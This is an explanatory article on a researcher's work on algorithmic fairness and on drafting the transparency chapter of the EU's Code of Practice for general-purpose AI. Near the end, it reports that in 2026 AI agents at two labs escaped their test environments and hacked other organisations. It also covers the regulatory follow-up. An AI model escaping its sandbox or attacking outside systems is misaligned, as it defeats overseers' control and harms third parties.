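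In a network of three people, Anna and Carla are both friends with Ben but not with each other. The resistance is 1 between Ben and each woman and 2 between the women. Each woman's resistances add up to 3 and Ben's add up to 2. A group's isolation is the average of its members' totals, so it is 3 for women and 2 for men. If Anna and Carla become friends, the resistance between any two people falls to 2/3 and everyone's total falls to 4/3. This closes the gap between women and men, and it also makes Ben better connected, even though he has no new friends.

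The team's program, ERG-Link, does this on a larger scale. It finds the most isolated group and considers every pair of unconnected people that includes at least one member of that group. It links the pair with the highest resistance between them, recalculates all the resistances and repeats until it has added a fixed number of links. Women were the more isolated group in all three networks the team studied.

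| Network | People | Links added | Isolation gap before | After ERG-Link | After random links | After links between close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,034 | 50 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 38.7 | 41.6 |
| UNC28, a university's Facebook network in 2005 | 3,985 | 5,000 | 22.4 | 8.8 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| Google+ | 3,508 | 5,000 | 276.4 | 37.1 | 129.4 | 276.4 |

In the Facebook network, adding 50 links, about 0.2% of the existing number, cut the gap by 75%. Adding links between people who were already close, which is roughly what "people you may know" features suggest, had almost no effect.

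In the original networks, women's isolation was almost twice men's in the Google+ data but only 4% higher in the university network. The Facebook and Google+ data each come from one user's circle of contacts, so they don't show that women are more isolated on those platforms in general.

ERG-Link also assumes that people accept the new links and pass information along them. It links the most distant pairs in the network, who may have little reason to do either. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest mixing these links with ordinary recommendations, and they have discussed a project with community organisations to connect refugees with local people.

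### Why averaging networks can widen a gap

A deep ensemble, a common way to improve neural networks, averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Schweighofer, the visiting doctoral student from Linz, and colleagues in Linz and Alicante studied who benefits from the improvement. They trained 1,000 networks on face photographs and medical images, then compared ensembles of ten with the average performance of their individual members on 15 tasks.

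The ensembles performed better on every task, but the benefits were often uneven. In predicting from FairFace photographs whether someone was at least 40, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, but the demographic-parity gap between men and women also grew by 2.2 points and the equal-opportunity gap by 1.7. Some other gaps stayed the same or narrowed slightly. The effect was smaller on medical images, where ensembles improved performance less.

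Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the effect to disagreement among the networks. Suppose one network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the ensemble corrects the second network's mistake. If both had given it 0.6, averaging would change nothing. A group on which the networks disagree more can therefore gain more from averaging.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained networks to tell shirts from T-shirts. Each input in one artificial group showed the same picture twice, while each input in the other showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment. Networks could rely on either picture in the second group, so they disagreed more, and that group got the benefit of averaging. In another experiment, the effect grew as the researchers increased the disagreement. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't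 explain why networks disagree more about one group's faces.

As a remedy, they recommend an established form of post-processing that leaves the trained networks unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off for turning a probability into a decision. This suits ensembles because their probabilities match real frequencies better than those of single networks, so a small change in the cut-off has a clear effect. With single networks, any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy. On the FairFace age task, separate cut-offs reduced the ensemble's gap to that of a single network without losing accuracy.

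To apply separate cut-offs, the user must know each person's group, and two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. These results do not reflect those drawbacks. The study also covers only image tasks, so the effect may differ for other kinds of data.

### Counting women and men in training text

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) measured how often men and women are mentioned in the kind of large text collections that language models learn from. For English, they counted words from a short list, such as "he" and "woman". That doesn't work in Spanish, where every noun has a gender, including the words for table and car. So they had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, find the nouns and pronouns in each sentence, decide which refer to people and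 give their grammatical gender. It got 89% of the words right in 100 sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand.

They applied the method to two samples of 1,000 sentences from each of four collections that exist in both languages.

| Collection | Male references per female reference, English | Male references per female reference, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Europarl (European Parliament debates) | 1.4–1.5 | 3.9–4.0 |
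| CCAligned (web pages) | 1.1 | 4.0–4.5 |
| Global Voices (news and stories) | 1.4 | 4.4–4.5 |
| WMT-News (news) | 3.1–3.4 | 5.2–6.0 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the English list omits words such as "doctor" while the Spanish method counts *doctor* and *doctora*. The Spanish method also counts masculine plurals as male, which is debatable because Spanish traditionally uses them for mixed groups, so *los profesores* can mean teachers of both sexes. Derner and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the convention itself makes women less visible and that guidelines now prefer naming both sexes. Their position is reasonable, but it means that a ratio of 4 to 1 does not show that the texts discuss four times as many men as women.

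In the Valencian texts, the ratio was between 2:1 and 3:1. Those texts are official bulletins and parliamentary records that developers had compiled to train a language model called Aitana-6.3B, so this work is the closest to a practical application.

The researchers also continued training a language model on texts with different gender ratios and found that the imbalance carried over into its output. Training on as few as 5,000 sentences that were balanced or favoured women significantly reduced the imbalance. This doesn't remove stereotypes, however, since a text with five male doctors and five female nurses also counts as balanced.

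A follow-up study, *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts* (Derner and Batistič, 2025), found that some models mentioned men and women about equally often, while others mentioned men far more often. Male-dominated output is therefore not inevitable in languages with grammatical gender.

### Justice, law and leaving the attribute out

Critics object that group fairness measures describe a model but can't determine whether its use is just. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, distinguishes the fairness of a procedure from how society should distribute benefits. For example, selecting men and women for job training at equal rates doesn't determine whether the places should go to people with good or poor prospects.

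Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, accept that a model with equal selection rates may not lead to just outcomes. They argue that one can still compare two models without knowing what perfect justice would be. If both are about equally accurate, the one with the smaller gap in selection rates is usually preferable. Similarly, under US anti-discrimination law, an employer may be able to justify a practice that disadvantages a group, but not if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same legitimate aims. A group measure can help identify such an alternative, though it can't determine which aims are legitimate.

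The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they pose to society. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that ERG-Link could help social networks do this, but their paper reports no case of a platform using it. The FairShap and deep-ensembles papers likewise describe experiments on research data, not systems in use.

Höltgen and Oliver also defend "fairness through unawareness", the practice of leaving the protected attribute out of a model. Researchers have long criticised it because other data can reveal the attribute and leaving out information may reduce accuracy. Höltgen and Oliver agree that it doesn't guarantee fairness, but they show that it can narrow gaps between groups with little or no loss of accuracy, especially in logistic regression, a simple and very common method that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of factors.

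They argue, in part, that turning probabilities into yes-or-no decisions can magnify a difference between groups. In an extreme case, a model gives everyone in one group a 55% chance of success and everyone in another 45%. These estimates may be right on average, but a 50% cut-off accepts everyone in the first group and rejects everyone in the second, so a 10-point difference in the data becomes a 100-point difference in acceptance rates. A model that doesn't use the group attribute may spread its estimates differently and still be about as accurate.

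Höltgen and Oliver give the practical example of an Austrian algorithm for allocating job-training programmes to unemployed people, which used gender as an input. Officials rejected accusations of discrimination by arguing that its predictions reflected people's real chances in the labour market. According to Höltgen and Oliver, a model without gender would have performed equally well and been fairer. If they are right, the officials could not justify their choice of model even if its predictions were accurate. Finding a fairer model still requires data on gender, because measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to each.

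## Drafting the EU Code of Practice and advising governments, 2024 to 2026

From September 2024 to July 2025, Oliver helped to draft the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to document these models, and the Code sets out how to comply. Oliver was responsible for the part on transparency, which covers what companies should record and who may see it. Knowing what data went into a model helps people check it for bias, but often only the company that built it has that information.

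### What the AI Act requires and what the Code adds

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- Keep technical documentation up to date, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluation. The provider must hand it over if the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, or a national authority requests it.
- Give information to "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, so that they understand its abilities and limits and can meet their own legal duties.
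- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties don't apply to free and open-source models whose parameters and architecture are public, unless the model poses "systemic risk". That category covers the most advanced models, and Article 55 also requires their providers to assess and reduce those risks.

Oliver's chapter covers only the first two duties. The AI Office itself wrote the template for the public training summary, and every provider has to use it, including those that have not signed the Code.

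Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can point to the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still find that the company broke the law. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected smaller fines.

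### Oliver's role and the timetable

The AI Office set up four working groups and appointed 13 unpaid experts as chairs and vice-chairs. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risks. Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two co-chairs for Working Group 1, Oliver for transparency and the law professor Alexander Peukert for copyright. Rishi Bommasani was Oliver's vice-chair.

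ELLIS Alicante (2024) announced Oliver's appointment as "Chair of the Transparency Working Group". No group had that name, but the phrase describes the work fairly well, because transparency and copyright ended up as separate chapters. Nobody chaired the Code as a whole, because the AI Office dropped its plan for a chair to coordinate all the groups.

The drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people. The AI Office had already collected 427 responses to a public consultation. The chairs published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025 and took comments on each, allowing two weeks for the first. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July, three weeks before the rules for general-purpose models took effect.

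### How the transparency rules changed

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version as a table of information, with one column for the authorities and one for downstream providers. Much of the table was general, and it ended with a question to participants about how to make it more detailed.

Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had the longest list of the whole process. It would have required companies to name the web crawlers (programs that collect pages) used to gather their training data, say what share of the data came from each source, and name the firms that employed people to create or label data.

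The third draft replaced the table with a much less demanding Model Documentation Form. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) presents the form as a user-friendly way to record everything in one place.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Tests and their results | All tests and their results | Only for models with systemic risk | Only for models with systemic risk, in the safety chapter |
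| People who label data | General details | Names of firms, number and location of workers | Methods and resources | Methods and resources |
| Energy and environment | Includes hardware location, energy sources and emissions | Adds the hardware's owner | Energy for training, computation for running the model | Same as third draft |
| How long to keep old versions | Not specified | Not specified | Until 10 years after the model leaves the market | Until 10 years after it enters the market |
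| Deadline for extra information to downstream providers | None | None | "Timely manner" | 14 days, save for exceptional circumstances |

Some of the material removed from the transparency part stayed elsewhere in the Code. The final copyright chapter commits signatories to publishing information about their crawlers, so copyright holders can see who is collecting their work. The 14-day deadline is also an improvement for small companies that depend on someone else's model.

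The removal of evaluation results is harder to defend. Article 53 mentions them for every provider, and both early drafts included them, but the final Form has no field for them. A provider of an ordinary model could therefore fill in every field and still record less than the Article describes.

The change to the storage period also matters. If a model enters the market in 2026 and leaves in 2031, the third draft would have required the company to keep its old documentation until 2041. The final text lets the company delete it in 2036, when products built on the model may still be in use.

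### What the Form records and who can see it

The final chapter commits signatories to documenting each model, giving the information to those entitled to it, and keeping it accurate and secure. The Form covers the model's identity, design, size, licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Most descriptions are short, with recommended lengths of 20 to 400 words. Companies may record the information in another format.

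The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes the whole Form, which lists up to three kinds of recipient for each item. Some items appear twice, with exact figures for one kind of recipient and approximate figures for another.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns) | To two significant figures | A range, such as 50–100 billion | The same range |
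| Kinds and sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the company cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Measures against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | In days | A range, such as 3–6 months | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
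| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

The AI Office has to request the information, stating its legal basis and purpose, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. Both must protect trade secrets. Downstream providers should get their part without asking.

A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, for example, can learn from the Form that the training data included web pages, but not what the provider did about bias in them. The company can request more information if it needs this to understand the model's limits or to comply with the Act, though the provider can still invoke trade secrets.

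The public has no right to see the Form, though the Code encourages companies to consider publishing some or all of it. The separate training summary is public, but researchers who test models from outside, such as those at ELLIS Alicante, can see the figures on computing and energy only if a company volunteers them.

### Who decided what the Code contains

Oliver and Bommasani are named on the front of the transparency chapter. The chairs wrote the text and did not need the participants' consensus, but the AI Office chose the chairs, designed the process, wrote the consultation questions and gave legal advice throughout.

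Companies that develop models had the best access to the chairs. They attended special workshops with them, whereas most other participants could only address the chairs in four plenary sessions, where few got to speak. The chairs could also meet separately with anyone who asked. The Act gives some basis for this difference, because it invites model providers to help draw up a code and other groups to support the process. Providers also had leverage, since a code that none of them signed would have been of little use.

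By 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code was published, 26 companies had signed it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had declared it adequate. The approval was so quick that the main bargaining must have taken place before publication. Nobody had voted on the text, and no single party controlled the drafting, signing and approval.

It is therefore hard to tell what Oliver personally achieved. Emissions and the names of data-labelling firms disappeared from the drafts between December and March, but the drafts don't show whether Oliver thought them unnecessary, companies objected, or the AI Office saw no legal basis for them. The chairs can't easily explain, because they signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

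The foundation's corporate funding could create a conflict of interest, but there is no obvious sign of one. Its main corporate donors, Intel and the Banco Sabadell Foundation, are not on the Commission's lists of signatories.

### Too much paperwork or too little disclosure

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). TechInformed reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the safety chapter but criticized the rest for "overreach". The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

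This is a weak criticism of Oliver's chapter. Most of the paperwork comes from Article 53, which applies to Meta and xAI anyway, and the Form mainly covers facts that a developer should already have. The heavier demands are on models with systemic risk. In the third draft, 16 of the 18 commitments applied only to those models, and only one was about transparency. xAI accepted the part with the most commitments and turned down the two shorter ones. Meta doesn't reject all voluntary codes either, since the European Commission lists it as a signatory of a separate code on AI-generated content.

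A stronger criticism is that the transparency chapter requires too little documentation and keeps too much of it secret. The chapter was cut after the second draft, and the public has no access to the documentation. In the chairs' defence, the Act itself treats this documentation as confidential and requires only the training summary to be published. The chairs could still have asked signatories to publish the less sensitive items, such as energy use, but fewer might have signed a stricter text.

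Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, the two MEPs who lead the European Parliament's work on implementing the Act, viewed the Code favourably. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they acknowledged the lobbying and time pressure but thought the Code had balanced industry's concerns with civil society's demands. Their judgement covered all three chapters, and much of the praise may have been for the safety chapter.

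### Signatures, enforcement and use since 2025

The first signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, but no Chinese company. The European Commission at one point listed 28 companies, plus xAI for the safety chapter. A later version lists 21, again with xAI separate. Eight companies, including Accexible and Lawise, no longer appear and one is new, with no explanation. The big developers all remain, so the drop probably has little effect on how much of the market the Code covers.

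Signatories also belong to a task force under the AI Office, which coordinates how they apply the Code. The task force first met on 30 January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market have until 2027 to comply (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

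Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Those subjects fall mostly under the safety chapter, so the case may not show much about how well the Form works.

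Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing.

No completed Form seems to be public, so the evidence of its use is indirect. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), a study of language models for the German public sector, bases 21 questions on the Form and the transparency chapter. The researchers used companies' websites, model descriptions and technical papers to try to answer these questions for 39 models. The Form thus served as a checklist for outsiders, which was not its main purpose.

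A related benchmark, *MÖVE* (2026), found that signatories documented their models only slightly better than other companies. Signatories did better on intended uses, licences and deployment advice, but not on training data, bias or energy. *MÖVE* therefore advises public bodies choosing a model not to treat a signature as a sign of thorough documentation.

This suggests that encouraging companies to publish has had little effect. It doesn't show that signatories are breaking their commitments, because the benchmark covers what outsiders can find out, and a company may have a complete Form that only the AI Office can request. To establish whether the confidential documentation is any better, the Office would have to request it and check the answers.

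### Advice to Spain and on international AI safety

Oliver has also advised on AI policy outside the Code. A *CV* from the Banco Sabadell Foundation describes Oliver as the only independent board member of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. The appointment brings outside expertise to the agency and lets Oliver see the rules from a regulator's perspective. National authorities are among those who receive the Form, which often gives them only ranges and rounded figures.

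Oliver is also Spain's representative on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report and chaired the Code's working group on technical measures against systemic risk. Panel members can comment on the evidence, but membership doesn't imply agreement with the report's conclusions.

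The same caution applies to the principles at the start of the Code's first draft, which Oliver presented jointly with the 12 other chairs and vice-chairs. They call for stricter measures against "uncertain risks of severe harm", so a lack of proof that a model is dangerous would not be enough reason to do nothing. They also support simpler compliance for small companies and credit open-source models with helping AI safety research. The draft was also meant to suit the next generation of models, so it assumed development would continue under rules that regulators could update quickly.
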